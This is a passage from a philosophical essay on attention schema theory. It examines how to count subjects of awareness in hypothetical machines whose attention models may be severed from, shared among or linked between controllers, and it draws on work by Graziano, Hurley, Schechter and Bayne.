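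So whether the altered nursery machine has any subjects depends on premise 1. If the premise is true, C1 and C2 add none, however well they steer, because the machine has no explicit model from which to conclude that it is aware. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore has a reason to reject the controller count, but not a reason to prefer counting loops to counting schemas, since both of those methods give zero.

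A controller with a poor schema, unlike one with no schema, could still count. In attention schema theory, the human schema is itself a caricature, yet people take themselves to be aware. The agent with the movable square had only hints about where its attention was, yet it controlled its attention almost perfectly. If such a schema also led a system to depict itself as aware, the system would count as one subject, not a fraction of one. There may be no exact point at which hints become too sparse to form a model, so the theory may not give a definite answer in borderline cases.

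### A network that steers well with no built-in schema

Some networks learn to control attention without being given a schema. In *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, Hu and Jacobs (2025) joined two networks. One performs a simple visual task, and the other processes the context and directs the first network's attention. After training, the second network favoured particular places and features, as human attention does.

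In *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, Morgan, Albanna and colleagues (2025) describe a network whose memory helps to direct its attention. It learned from occasional rewards alone to detect when a pattern changed orientation, with a cue showing where the change was likely. Like monkeys on the same task, it was faster and more accurate at the cued place, and this advantage grew with the cue's reliability. It also kept its priorities through delays and reactivated them before an expected change.

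Such a network might have a schema even though its designers didn't include one, because its memory might have come to serve as one, as the movable square did. But a memory that holds spatial priorities might only record where attention should go, whereas a schema describes where attention is. When attention is where it should be, the two match, so someone who decoded "left" from the memory couldn't tell which they had found.

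To test whether the memory state is a plan or tracks attention itself, we could cue the network to attend to the left and then flash something bright on the right to capture its attention. If the memory state still indicates left, it is probably a plan. If it changes to right when attention does, it tracks attention itself. We would also have to check that the state isn't just registering the flash, for example by shifting attention directly inside the network without changing the picture. In both tests, we should be able to learn more about attention from the state than from the visual input and the controller's latest command. Otherwise our decoder might be inferring attention from ordinary visual information, as the separate network partly did in the ball-tracking study.

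A state that tracks attention counts as a schema only if the network's own processes can read it, not just our decoder. We could test this by altering the state so that it wrongly indicates that attention has drifted to the right. If the controller uses the state as a model, it should push attention to the left. Some other process, such as one that reports what the network is attending to or predicts which objects it will miss, should also err as if attention had drifted right. If only the controller responded, the state might be just an internal step in the control rule.

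These tests could show that the network has an explicit model of attention and uses it for control. To satisfy premise 1, the model would also have to give the network the information that it is aware of something, which presumably requires representing the network as the one attending. Morgan and colleagues present their network as a model of attention, not as a subject, and a network has no obvious need to represent itself to learn to detect a change in orientation.

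If careful tests found no explicit model, the theory would imply that the network contains no subject, even though it behaves much like a monkey on this task. We would then have an actual case of good control without a schema. We would have to run the same kinds of test on the monkey's brain to find out whether the monkey has a schema.

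## Does a schema without a controller count?

Suppose the engineer puts M back into the nursery machine but cuts the lines from it to C1 and C2. M still tracks which images and sounds are winning, and speech can still draw on it, so if a parent asks, the machine answers that it is aware of the child's face. C1 and C2 keep steering, using only the camera and microphone signals. Counting schemas gives one subject, but counting loops gives none, because neither controller uses M any more. The two methods agreed when the schema was missing but disagree here, so we can use this case to decide between them.

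### Four schemas outside the loop

The schema in this machine is a severed schema. Three other faults can look similar. A misattached schema depicts attention to something that isn't getting any, as when M depicts the machine as aware of the child's voice while a passing lorry dominates A2. An orphaned schema outlasts the attention it models, much as a phantom limb outlasts an arm. M would be orphaned if it kept running after A1 and A2 stopped. A stored description is information about attention that nothing updates, such as a file in the machine's memory describing the machine as able to take mental possession of faces and voices.

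The severed schema is the only case where nothing but control is missing. A misattached schema still supplies its controllers with information, though the information about one item is wrong. An orphaned schema has nothing left to steer, and a stored description doesn't track anything.

### Awareness without attention

Graziano and Webb come closest to our question when they ask whether someone could be aware of a thing without attending to it. Some studies suggest that people can categorise natural scenes, or tell male faces from female ones, with almost no attention to spare. But people in that situation still have some attention available, and other researchers reject the conclusion that they are aware without attention.

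Suppose an apple activates someone's visual system while other signals are winning the competition for attention. The schema might mistakenly represent the person as attending to the apple. The brain would then hold a complete S+A+V, and according to Graziano and Webb, "this is all that would be necessary to have awareness without attention".

Graziano and Webb consider awareness without attention unlikely, though not impossible, for two reasons. First, the brain may need attention to bind the parts of a representation together, as Anne Treisman proposed. If so, it may be unable to join an unattended apple to the schema, and would then have no basis for concluding that it was aware of the apple. Second, unattended signals are weak and have little effect on behaviour, so even if the brain did mistakenly conclude that it was aware of the apple, the person would probably be unable to report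 it.

If the first reservation is right, the mistaken awareness never forms, whereas if the second is right, it forms but the person is kept from mentioning it. Thorat and Chopra describe an experiment in which people linked the orientation of a striped patch to its location even when a mask kept them from noticing the patch. This is evidence of binding without awareness, but it doesn't support the first reservation or count against it, because an unnoticed patch can still attract attention and so the experiment doesn't show binding without attention.

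Neither reservation mentions control, but we shouldn't read too much into that, because the person's schema still helps to control attention to everything else and the attention loop is intact. The mistake adds an item to what one subject takes itself to be aware of, and a gap in the schema removes one, but neither changes the number of subjects. We can infer from the passage that, for Graziano and Webb, the schema's content determines what someone is aware of, even when that content is false.

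### The case for counting a severed schema

In their chapter, Graziano and Webb describe an imaginary robot that insists it is aware. Several sections later, they introduce control as one of three uses for the schema. They also say that an engineer could make a brain insist on anything, even that it is a cosmic squirrel, by inserting the right information into its low-level models. Presumably that information could produce the claim without being used for control.

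The severed machine meets a condition in the chapter that sounds like control. Under this condition, a machine is equipped to insist that it is aware of something if it can direct attention to that thing and has a model of its attentional state. In the severed machine, C1 and C2 still direct attention, though they don't use the model to do it.

Suppose the engineer cuts the lines while the machine is halfway through telling a parent that it is aware of the child's face. Nothing changes on the path from attention to M to speech, so the machine finishes the sentence for the same reasons it began it. If a subject is whatever takes itself to be aware, anyone who counts subjects by loops has to hold that the machine stopped taking itself to be aware mid-sentence, even though everything that led it to take itself to be aware is still there.

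A person with the same injury would struggle to read in a noisy café. They could report that the quarrel was distracting them from the page, but the information behind this report wouldn't help them return to it. Their schema might still depict control over attention that they had partly lost, an error the theory allows. Most of us would call this a disorder of attention and still count the person as a subject.

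The case for counting an orphaned schema is weaker. If someone's attention stopped completely, both of Graziano and Webb's reservations would apply to everything the person might be aware of. The brain might be unable to bind any item to the schema, and no signal would be strong enough to affect speech much. In the nursery machine, though, the engineer could connect speech directly to M. Graziano points out that the brain generates much of its arm schema internally, which is how a phantom limb can persist. If M worked this way, it could continue to depict attention moving between a face and a voice after both attention processes had stopped. The machine would still take itself to be aware, though it would be wrong about nearly everything.

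### Why a stored description doesn't count

Even if information is enough to make something a subject, textbook knowledge about attention is not an attention schema. A page of a neuroscience textbook would therefore not count as a subject on that basis, and neither would a machine that stores the page. In Graziano's example, the brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow but apparently no model that monitors it. People can read about this blood flow, then think and talk about it, but they can't intuit it, in his sense of having a model that the brain builds automatically. Reading about attention gives someone the same kind of knowledge.

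The machine's file is like the book. It describes the machine's attention in general and contains nothing about what the machine is attending to now. If the file contains "I am aware of the face", the machine will report this whether the camera points at the child or the ceiling.

Chandaria and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models. These models can produce text about their own architecture but, according to the paper, they have no internal representation of their own modelling that they use in their computation. The lack of updating would be enough to exclude a stored description, although the paper's point sounds like one about control. If the engineer arranged for A1 and A2 to rewrite the file many times a second, in enough detail to track what each was favouring, the file would come close to being a severed schema, even if it controlled nothing.

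It is unclear how often a schema must be updated to remain a schema. A pause of a twentieth of a second surely doesn't disqualify it, but after a year without updates it is surely just a record. There may be no exact point in between at which the number of subjects drops to zero.

### The case against

Someone who counts loops can reply that a schema cut off from its controller isn't really a schema. Graziano and Webb say one could argue that all of the brain's internal models, including sensory ones, are control models. If so, M stopped being a model when it lost its role in control, and it is now only a display.

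But they mean control in a wide sense. A visual model of a coffee cup counts because it helps someone act on or around the cup. Answering a parent's question is also an action, and the severed machine uses M to choose its answer. To exclude M, the loop counter needs the narrower requirement that a schema help control the attention it models.

Several recent checklists for assessing AI systems seem to include this requirement. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues' 2023 list of indicators of consciousness has one for attention schema theory: "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, from January 2026, describes the schema as an internal model "with the function of controlling attention". One of Chandaria and colleagues' indicators, drawn from several theories, requires attention modelling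 that "reinfluences attention".

These wordings set different conditions. A severed schema clearly doesn't reinfluence attention. Whether it enables control depends on whether a model can enable something that never happens, as a map can enable a walk that nobody takes. It could also have the function of controlling attention without performing that function.

The 2026 model is also inconsistent on this point. Its description of the theory mentions control, but its "Attentional Schema" indicator requires only explicit representations of attentional states that are distinct from attention itself. An expert answering the survey question about the severed machine would therefore have to say yes. Probably none of these writers had severed schemas in mind. They wanted evidence that would raise or lower the probability of consciousness, and a model that helps control attention may be good evidence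 even if control isn't necessary.

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, quote the 2023 indicator and propose a test of both control and report. Researchers would look inside an AI system for a variable that seems to represent the system itself, alter it, and check whether the system's priorities and reports change predictably. The test is meant to distinguish reports that depend on internal states from fluent imitation of human text.

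A severed schema would pass half of this test, because its owner's reports would change but its priorities wouldn't. That half may be enough for the stated aim, since it would show that the reports depend on an internal state. The other half would help to show that the state represents attention and isn't, for example, just a plan for what to say next.

### A schema that is for control but isn't controlling

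Perhaps a schema must have the function of controlling attention but need not be performing that function now. This is a middle view between requiring control and ignoring it. Similarly, a heart that has stopped is still a heart because its function is still to pump blood. The wording of the 2026 model fits this view well, and so does premise 2 of the derivation, if we read "serves the control" as "is for the control".

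This gives attractive answers in the cases so far. The table shows how many subjects the nursery machine would contain on each view, and it includes one further case.

| State of the schema | Current information is enough | Must be controlling attention now | Must have the function of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misattached | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orphaned but still running | 1 | 0 | 1 |
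| Stored description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never connected to a controller | 1 | 0 | Depends on where functions come from |

In the last case, an engineer builds a second nursery machine with the same parts as the severed one, but never intends M to guide anything. The engineer includes M only so that parents can ask what the machine is attending to. The two machines now work the same way and give the same answers. They differ only in that M once informed C1 and C2 in the first machine.

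On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, a part's function depends on history. Roughly, its function is whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that explains why such parts still exist. This works well for people. Someone born with no connection between schema and controller would still have a schema of a kind that evolved to control attention, just as a child born with a paralysed arm still has an arm. But a machine may have no such ancestry. If its functions come from what its designer intended, the first nursery machine contains a subject and the second doesn't, even though the two now work in the same way. If the second engineer had meant to connect M but forgot, the second machine would contain a subject too.

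That is hard to accept if a subject is whatever takes itself to be aware. It also conflicts with the principle behind Schechter's duplication strategy, that if something is sufficient for experience, so is anything intrinsically just like it.

Someone could ignore M's history and say that M has the function of control if it would help control attention once connected to a controller. The two machines then get the same answer. But almost any accurate, up-to-date model of attention would be useful to a controller that could read it, so the requirement would exclude very few schemas, and we would in effect be counting schemas again.

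The historical version is harder to apply to trained systems. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, for example, the movable square carried information about the agent's spotlight even when the agent hardly needed it. If the square's movements earned few extra points, it is unclear whether training produced them for control or as a by-product.

Evolved schemas raise a similar problem, because Graziano and Webb warn against assuming that a trait has only one function. Teeth, for example, are for chewing but are also partly adapted for social signalling. Graziano and Webb suggest that a schema may have first helped control attention and later taken on other jobs, including information integration and social perception, and that the mix may vary between species. If a species' schema had long ago stopped helping to control attention, a defender of the middle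 view would have to decide whether that former function still counts. It seems odd that we should need to settle this to count the subjects in one of these animals.

### Why should both roles settle the count?

Thorat and Chopra distinguish the schema's role in controlling attention from its role in supplying claims of awareness. They argue that the schema's usefulness for control doesn't establish that it supplies those claims. More generally, they say that support for one step in a theory must not automatically count as support for later steps.

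The same caution applies to the number of subjects, because the theory uses control to explain why a brain would model its attention, not why that brain takes itself to be aware. A thermometer installed to regulate a boiler may also show the household how warm the house is, and it can keep doing so after someone disconnects the boiler. Likewise, M can keep supplying the information behind "I am aware" after it stops guiding C1 and C2. Under premise 3, we count independent sources of that conclusion, so we count M. To get zero, someone who counts loops has to require that a schema guide a controller, a condition taken from the explanation of why schemas exist.

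Awareness may be linked to other useful abilities besides control. In their review of experiments, Thorat and Chopra find the best evidence for a link with attentional control, but also some for a link with judging one's own accuracy. They describe a 2011 study of GY, a man with blindsight. The researchers adjusted the contrast of the stimuli until GY was about equally accurate in his normal field (76 per cent) and his blind field (79 per cent). He reported seeing 43 per cent of the stimuli in the normal field and 3 per cent in the blind field. When he could bet on his answers, his bets matched his accuracy better in the normal field (a correlation of 0.52) than in the blind field (0.30).

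This evidence comes from a single patient, and Thorat and Chopra leave open whether one process underlies both links. But if the attention schema also helped people judge their own accuracy, it would still be useful when cut off from its controller, and it would be arbitrary to make the number of subjects depend on only one of its two functions.

The best reason for keeping control in the account is that it may help determine what M is a model of. A state that varies with attention may also vary with the brightness of the picture or the loudness of the room. If a controller uses the state to correct attention, and the corrections work, we have good reason to say that the state represents attention. But reports could also provide good reason. If the second machine's answers track its attention when attention and brightness vary independently, M represents attention there too, even though no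 controller has ever used it.

So the theory, as Graziano and Webb explain it, favours counting the severed schema as one subject. That count depends entirely on the schema's second role, informing claims to be aware. This role has less support than the first, because the experiments on cues and distractors are mostly evidence about control. If people's claims to be aware turned out to draw on something other than their model of attention, M would not be a subject in the severed machine, and reconnecting it to C1 and C2 wouldn't make it one.

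## What makes an attention loop one loop?

Even someone who counts a severed schema as a subject has to say when two controllers, two attention processes or two schemas belong to the same subject. In the nursery machine, two controllers use one schema, and the number of attention loops depends on the unity condition we choose. Attention schema theory doesn't include such a condition, but its account of attention and awareness suggests several, and philosophers who study the unity of consciousness have proposed others.

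### A model of the same attention

Perhaps a schema and a controller belong to the same loop when the schema represents the attention that the controller steers. This condition correctly excludes models of other people's attention. Someone at dinner who sees a friend glance at the door, and looks there too, uses a model of the friend's attention to steer their own. The model and the controller are in the same brain, and the model informs the controller, but they don't form an attention loop because the model represents the friend's attention while the controller steers the diner's.

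The condition gives the wrong result when a parent shakes a rattle to draw a baby's attention away from a plug socket. The parent has a model of the baby's attention, uses it to decide when to shake harder, and so changes the attention that the model describes. The schema, controller and controlled attention all seem to be present, but nobody would say that the parent's brain and the baby's attention together make up a subject.

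We also need to know when a model and a controller concern the same attention. M models both A1 and A2, but C1 controls only A1. Whether they concern the same attention depends on whether A1 and A2 are one attention or two, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

### Influence that runs all the way round

A loop is a circle of influence, so another natural condition is that influence has to run all the way round. We can make this exact by drawing the nursery machine as a directed graph, with a point for each part and an arrow wherever one part acts on another. There are six arrows:

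- A1 → M and A2 → M
- M → C1 and M → C2
- C1 → A1 and C2 → A2

A simple circuit is a route that follows the arrows back to where it started without passing through any other part twice. The machine has two, M → C1 → A1 → M and M → C2 → A2 → M. There can't be a third, because every circuit passes through M and each controller has only one route back to M.

A set of parts is strongly connected if each part can reach every other part by following the arrows. The machine's five parts are strongly connected. For example, A1 reaches A2 through M and C2, and C2 reaches C1 through A2 and M. So the graph contains two simple circuits but only one strongly connected component.

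The whole is an easier unit to count by than the circuit, because wholes never overlap. If X and Y can reach each other, and Y and Z can too, then so can X and Z, so strong connection sorts every part into exactly one group. Circuits can share parts, as these two share M, and they multiply quickly. If each of the five parts had an arrow to each of the others, there would be 84 simple circuits and still one whole.

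Strong connection gives sensible answers in several earlier cases. Once the engineer cuts the lines from M to the controllers, no path from M leads back to it, so there is no loop. An uploaded mind and its copy run on separate computers with no arrows between them, so they are two wholes.

But this condition is too weak to count people who talk to each other as separate subjects. Ann and Ben, the couple quarrelling in the café, each have a schema, a controller and an attention process, joined in a circle. What Ann attends to affects what she says, which affects what Ben attends to, and the same happens in the other direction. This adds an arrow from Ann's attention to Ben's and another back, so all six parts can reach one another. If being strongly connected were enough, Ann and Ben would be one subject for as long as the quarrel lasted, and two people who wrote to each other would also be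 one subject, though a slower one.

We could count only the circuits that contain a schema, a controller and an attention process. That gives two for Ann and Ben, which is right, but it also gives two for the nursery machine.

| What we count | Nursery machine | Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with a schema, a controller and an attention process | 2 | 2 |
| Strongly connected wholes | 1 | 1 |
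| Subjects we would expect | 1, if M is the only source of "I am aware" | 2 |

Neither method gets both cases right. Counting schemas would get both right, but it would also count several subjects in a person whose brain used different models of attention for different tasks. If the loop is to help determine the number of subjects, we need to look at what kind of influence each arrow stands for, as well as where it points.

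### One limited capacity

Limited capacity seemed a promising way to tell one attention from another, so we might also say that signals belong to one loop when they compete for the same capacity. This separates Ann from Ben. If Ben concentrates harder on the menu, he has less attention left for the music, but Ann has as much as before. His concentration may annoy and distract her, but it doesn't use up her capacity. Experimenters can look for shared capacity by making one task harder and checking whether performance on another gets worse.

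Suppose two uploaded minds run on one computer. Sharing a processor wouldn't make their signals compete in the relevant sense, because a mind that received less processing time would run more slowly, but the same signals would win within it. If the minds also shared a short-term store with room for only four items, their signals would compete for that limited capacity, since an item from one mind could push out an item from the other. Each mind would still have its own schema and conclude for itself that it is aware, so we should still count two subjects.

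Requiring one shared capacity leads to the opposite error in the nursery machine. Images never compete with sounds there, so we would count two loops, even though one model holds the information behind "I am aware of the face and the voice". Shared capacity seems useful for deciding what makes up one attention process, but we can't use it to determine how many attention processes can belong to one loop.

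### One bound representation

In S+A+V, one representation links self, attention and object. Graziano and Webb compare this with theories on which consciousness depends on binding information, on a brain-wide workspace, or on networks settling into a single coherent state. They hold that integration alone isn't enough, because the brain also has to construct the information about awareness. We could say that parts belong to one loop when they contribute to one S+A+V representation.

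This criterion resolves the case of the parent and the rattle. The parent's model links the baby, the baby's attention and the plug socket, but the baby's brain can't use any of that model to conclude "I am aware of the socket". Under the same criterion, the nursery machine has one loop, because M depicts one self as aware of both the face and the voice.

The difficulty is the word "bound", which might mean only that the representation depicts its elements as belonging together. Suppose two houses each have a nursery machine, the two machines are unconnected, and an engineer edits both schemas so that each depicts a single self aware of everything in both houses. The edit gives the machines some false information, but it doesn't join them.

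The philosopher Susan Hurley called the general form of this objection the "just more content" argument. Ward, in *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, explains it with two mental states, one that an object is a pencil and the other that it is red. Suppose we try to explain why they belong to one perspective by adding a third state, whose content is that the other two belong together. We then have three states and still haven't explained what unites them.

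Consistency among the contents isn't enough to make an attention loop one loop either. Hurley (1998), in *The Reappearing Self*, the introduction to her book *Consciousness in Action*, points out that separate centres of consciousness can have consistent contents, and that it is even conceivable for one centre to duplicate everything in another. If an upload and its copy ran in perfect step, for example, nothing in what they represented would show that there were two of them.

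"Bound" could instead mean that the models act on one another, or that the same processes can read them together. The "just more content" argument doesn't apply to this version. But binding is then a causal relation, so we still have to say which causal relations count as binding.

### Hurley's knots of feedback

Hurley's positive account is partly causal, and it resembles an attention loop in some ways. She treats people and other animals with minds as "dynamic singularities", places in a wider field of causes and effects where many feedback loops tangle together. Thompson, in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, glosses the idea as "a knot or tangle". Hurley's example is a circus performer who grips a dagger in the mouth, balances a sword on its point, and climbs up one side of a ladder and down the other. Every movement both causes and results from signals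 in many feedback channels, some of which stay inside the body while others pass through the surroundings before they return. The tangle is centred on the performer and moves with them, but it has no sharp edges.

An attention loop would be one strand in such a knot. Hurley's picture handles Ann and Ben better than strong connection does, because it lets us treat them as two dense knots with a few links between them. We can count knots without finding their exact boundaries, as we do with hills. But people may disagree about whether to count a hill with two summits once or twice, and the nursery machine is a bit like that. Its two circuits meet at M, and we can't tell from the density of the feedback whether they form one knot.

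Hurley doesn't think that a shared knot, or "dynamic singularity", is enough for a unified consciousness. According to Ward, she suggests two requirements that may each be necessary and may together be sufficient. The states have to depend on one dynamic singularity, and they have to be coherent enough to make up one perspective. If someone indicated with the right hand that there was a single light, wholly red, and at the same moment indicated with the left hand that there was a single light, wholly green, we couldn't make sense of one perspective that included both.

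She also warns against inferring the features of a mind from the features of the machinery beneath it. For example, a unified consciousness needn't be located in one place in the brain. Likewise, finding one loop in the wiring doesn't by itself show that there is one subject. Attention schema theory connects the two through premise 1, the claim that a system takes itself to be aware because of its schema, but Hurley's warning is a good reason to state that premise explicitly.

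### Direct and indirect influence

Ann and Ben affect each other only by speaking, gesturing, listening and looking. Schechter's direct-interaction test, developed for split-brain patients, builds on such observations. In *The Subject in Neuropsychology* (2015), she reconstructs the early researchers' view that a patient's two hemispheres interact through behaviour and sensation, much as two people do. A patient's left hand might trace the letters of a word on the back of the right hand so that the other hemisphere can feel them. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018), Schechter calls such interaction indirect.

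In a blog post about the book, *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains: The Duality Claims*, Schechter explains why the distinction should matter for counting. We normally think that perceiving causes believing and not the other way round. We don't treat cases like the beer in the fridge, where a belief leads to a perception, as exceptions, because the rule covers only direct interaction, which doesn't go through action and perception. She argues that indirect interactions are too varied to explain what makes a state a belief or a perception. If thinking consists of states that interact directly in certain ways, then a thinker is a system in which those states can interact directly.

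Applied to attention loops, this would separate Ann from Ben. It would also separate the parent from the baby, because the parent can affect the baby's attention only by moving a hand, and the rattle can affect it only through the baby's eyes and ears.

The simplest version of the condition is too broad, because it treats any direct influence between two parts as enough to join them into one loop. Schechter discusses Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are linked at the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Some evidence suggests that when one twin closes her eyes, she can see what the other is looking at. Schechter says we can know that they are two thinkers without finding out whether this involves direct interaction between their mental states.

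The opposite version, that the parts of one loop never interact indirectly, is too strict. The philosopher Luke Roelofs raised this worry in the comments on Schechter's post, suggesting that people may recognise some of their own emotions only by sensing changes in their faces or bodies. Schechter replied that indirect interaction happens within a mind all the time. The test is whether the states can interact in the ways typical of their kinds, as when seeing something leads to a judgement about it. Control of attention can be indirect too. The reader in the café steers attention partly by turning their eyes back to the page. This influence passes out through the muscles and back in through the eyes, but that is no reason to count the reader as two subjects.

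"Direct" is harder to define without already knowing where one mind ends. Suppose the engineer replaces the cable from M to C1 with a lamp that flashes M's estimates to a light sensor on C1. If C1 is part of the same system as M, the lamp connects them directly, as the cable did. If C1 is a separate system, M's side is acting and C1 is perceiving. We would have to draw the boundary before we could classify the lamp. For people, we could define action and perception by muscles and sense organs, but that wouldn't help with a machine.

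Schechter accepts that we have to go back and forth, starting with physically distinct candidates, such as the two hemispheres, and revising them as we learn how they behave. That seems a sensible way to do research, but if a counting rule depended on it, people who started with different candidates might get different counts. Gottlieb and Fischer notice a similar circularity in counting minds by counting independent systems, and they hope to limit it by defining independence in terms of what a system can do alone.

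Attention schema theory suggests another solution, although Graziano doesn't propose it. In the account of attention that the theory adopts, something can affect a competition either by entering it or by biasing it. Ann's remark can change what Ben attends to only if its sound wins some of his attention from the coffee machine and the music. Ben's own controller can bias the competition towards Ann's voice without entering it.

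We could therefore call an influence direct if it doesn't first have to compete for attention. We can apply this definition without first deciding what a mind is or where its edges are, because we can identify the competition by its limited capacity. The lamp inside the machine has a direct influence because C1's sensor has nothing else to respond to. The influence would be indirect if the sensor faced the room and had to pick out the flashes from among toys and headlights. The rattle's influence is indirect because the baby might attend to the socket instead.

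The answer for the Hogan twins would depend on facts that nobody seems to have established. If what Tatiana sees reaches Krista as another sight that Krista may or may not attend to, the influence is indirect in this sense, even though it travels through nerves. If the mechanism that controls Tatiana's attention could also bias Krista's, their loops would be joined to some extent.

Directness in a brain is probably a matter of degree, so the definition isn't perfectly sharp. Signals compete at every stage of processing, and even a signal from a person's schema might compete with others on its way to the controller. Still, there is a large difference between a signal that must become something the person notices and one that helps determine what they notice.

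### Access unity and phenomenal unity

These conditions concern the parts of a mechanism, whereas philosophers have more often asked what makes two experiences belong to one consciousness. In 2003, Bayne and Chalmers distinguished phenomenal unity from access unity, in which contents are jointly available. Gottlieb and Fischer give the example of Carmichael, who smells cigar smoke and hears a trumpet in a jazz club. Access unity would let him say that the smoke is stronger near the trumpet player. Phenomenal unity concerns what it is like for him to have the two experiences together, beyond what each is like alone.

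Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, describes experiences as phenomenally unified when a single experience includes them. In his example, Carmichael's experiences of the smoke and the trumpet are both part of his overall experience of the club. Bayne finds it plausible that someone whose experiences of A and B are phenomenally unified must also have an experience of A-and-B.

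The two kinds of unity usually go together, but Bayne gives reasons to think one could occur without the other. In one experiment, three-year-olds sort cards by colour, and the experimenter then tells them to sort by animal instead. They typically carry on sorting by colour, although they can usually say what they ought to be doing. They seem to be conscious of the new rule but unable to use it in sorting. In another experiment, adults had to press one key if they saw a certain letter and a different key if they didn't, while other stimuli masked some of the letters. When they hurried, they tended to press the correct key for a masked letter and then apologise for making a mistake. Arguably they had seen the letter, and the information was available to guide their key presses but not their speech. Bayne concludes that when contents aren't available to the same processes, this is good evidence,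 but not proof, that the experiences aren't phenomenally unified.

Attention schema theory can give us a test for access unity. For any two pieces of information in a system's models, we can ask whether the same processes of thought and speech can use them together. We might ask the nursery machine, for example, whether the child it is looking at is the child it can hear. If it can work out the answer by combining what M holds about A1 and A2, those contents are jointly available, at least for report and reasoning.

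The theory can't supply phenomenal unity because it posits no experiences to be unified. At most, it can explain why a system takes its experiences to be unified: its schema depicts one self aware of both the face and the voice. Hurley's argument shows why that isn't enough. Anyone who believes that phenomenal unity makes one subject will need something besides attention schema theory to count subjects.

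Access unity has its own drawback, because it can hold between the first and second of three contents, and between the second and third, but not between the first and third. Suppose the nursery machine also has a sense of touch. Its speech can use information about the face and the voice, and a robot arm can use information about the voice and the child's temperature, but no process can use the face and the temperature together. Then joint availability doesn't sort the contents into separate groups, as strong connection always does, so the two conditions won't always agree.

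### The conditions that survive

No single condition gives the right number in every case, but some of them make up for each other's faults. The strongest combination seems to be this:

> A set of parts is one attention loop if it meets five conditions. (1) It contains at least one attention process and, for each one, a controller that steers it using a schema of that process. (2) Every part can affect every other part. (3) These effects travel by direct routes within the set. (4) The same processes of report, reasoning and control can use all the contents of its schemas together. (5) No larger set that includes it meets conditions 1 to 4.

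As above, an influence is direct if it doesn't first have to compete for attention. We need shared capacity to define what counts as one attention process, but it isn't a separate requirement. We keep binding only in its causal form, as condition 4.

| Condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. A controller uses a schema of the attention it steers | The theory, if a schema has to serve control |
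| 2. Every part can affect every other | The theory describes the circle; graph theory adds the idea that all mutually reachable parts make one whole |
| 3. The routes are direct | Imported from Schechter, restated with the theory's account of attention |
| 4. The contents are jointly available | The theory explains how contents become available; using joint availability to decide what belongs to one subject is imported |
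| 5. No larger set qualifies | Imported |

Under the rule, the nursery machine has one loop, provided that its speech and other processes can use what M holds about the face and the voice together. M, C1 and A1 alone would meet the first four conditions, but they are part of a larger set that also meets them. Ann and Ben make two loops because every route between them has to compete for somebody's attention. The parent and the baby don't form a joint loop for the same reason. One loop can also contain several schemas, so a person who learned a new way of following voices in a noisy room wouldn't gain a second subject.

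Condition 3 is mainly what separates people from one another, and condition 5 keeps us from counting the machine's two circuits separately. Neither condition comes from Graziano. Someone could accept all of attention schema theory and reject both without contradiction, but would then need another reason to count Ann and Ben as two.

Joint availability can be partial, so two sets that each meet all five conditions may share parts. In the machine with a sense of touch, one set might include the face and the voice, and another the voice and the temperature. Under the rule, these would be two overlapping loops, and we would need a further argument to say whether they made two subjects, one, or no definite number.

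## What happens when loops share parts, nest or overlap?

Suppose the engineer replaces M in the nursery machine with two schemas. M1 tracks the competition among images and informs C1, while M2 tracks the competition among sounds and informs C2. Each schema has its own model of the self and its own loudspeaker, so one half of the machine reports being aware of the child's face and the other of the child's voice. The combined rule gives two loops, which matches the two independent sources of "I am aware". The case becomes puzzling only when the engineer starts to connect the halves.

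### One cable, then another

A first cable lets M1 send M2 its estimate of which image is winning. The listening half can now work out whether the child it hears is the child in view, and it may take itself to be aware of both the face and the voice. M2 can't affect M1, so the watching half gains nothing and there are still two loops under the rule.

The engineer then adds a return cable. At most once an hour, if M2 has registered a siren, the cable shifts M1's estimate slightly. All six parts can now affect one another, so the graph has one strongly connected whole instead of two. If strong connection were the only condition, adding this weak link would be enough to turn two subjects into one.

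Joint availability can prevent this. Both loudspeakers can use what M1 sends, but only one can use what M2 holds, so the contents of the two schemas aren't available to the same processes. Joint availability no longer prevents it if a single system for speech, reasoning and action reads both schemas, even if that system sends nothing back to them.

| Cables between the schemas | Loops if each half has its own speech | Loops if one system reads both schemas |
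|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| M1 to M2 only | 2 | 2 |
| M1 to M2, and a very weak return | 2 | 1 |
| Full exchange both ways | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the weak return cable changes the count from two to one, although the machine's reports stay much the same and it controls its attention almost exactly as before. It is hard to believe that this change removes a subject.

With separate speech, the count changes only when the last of the contents is shared. If M2 passes on everything except one faint hum, we would still count two loops, because the rule requires all the contents to be available together. If M2 passed on the hum too, we would count one. An ordinary person might fail such a strict test, as the people who pressed the right key for a masked letter and then apologised arguably did. Requiring only that most contents be available together, or that links have a certain strength,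 would still set a threshold.

### What a threshold would cost

Attention schema theory includes no threshold for how strong a link must be. Any threshold we chose would also imply that two machines could differ by one subject because a cable in one was a fraction of a per cent better.

A threshold can also make the wholes overlap. Suppose schemas M1, M2 and M3 form a chain in which each passes half of its variation to the next, and two schemas belong together only if one's influence on the other is at least 30 per cent. M1 then belongs with M2, and M2 with M3, but M1 does not belong with M3 because its influence on M3 is only 25 per cent. Applying the threshold to each link separately would avoid this overlap, but it would also join the two ends of a chain of ten such links, even though only about 0.1 per cent of the variation would get through.

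Some thresholds may be natural. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) consider the possibility that a system changes abruptly as its parts become more connected, as a beam bends a little more with each added gram and then snaps. Attention might change in this way. With weak links, A1 and A2 would select their winners separately, but above a certain link strength, a win in one might always force a matching win in the other. That strength would be a good place to draw the line. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that we have no reason to expect such a change in every way of joining two systems, or to expect it exactly where two minds become one.

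### Two drivers at one wheel

Without the microphone, the machine has a single attention process, A, in which images compete. Two model-controller pairs steer A, M1 with C1 and M2 with C2, and each pair has its own self-model and loudspeaker. C1 favours the child's face and C2 a toy on the floor.

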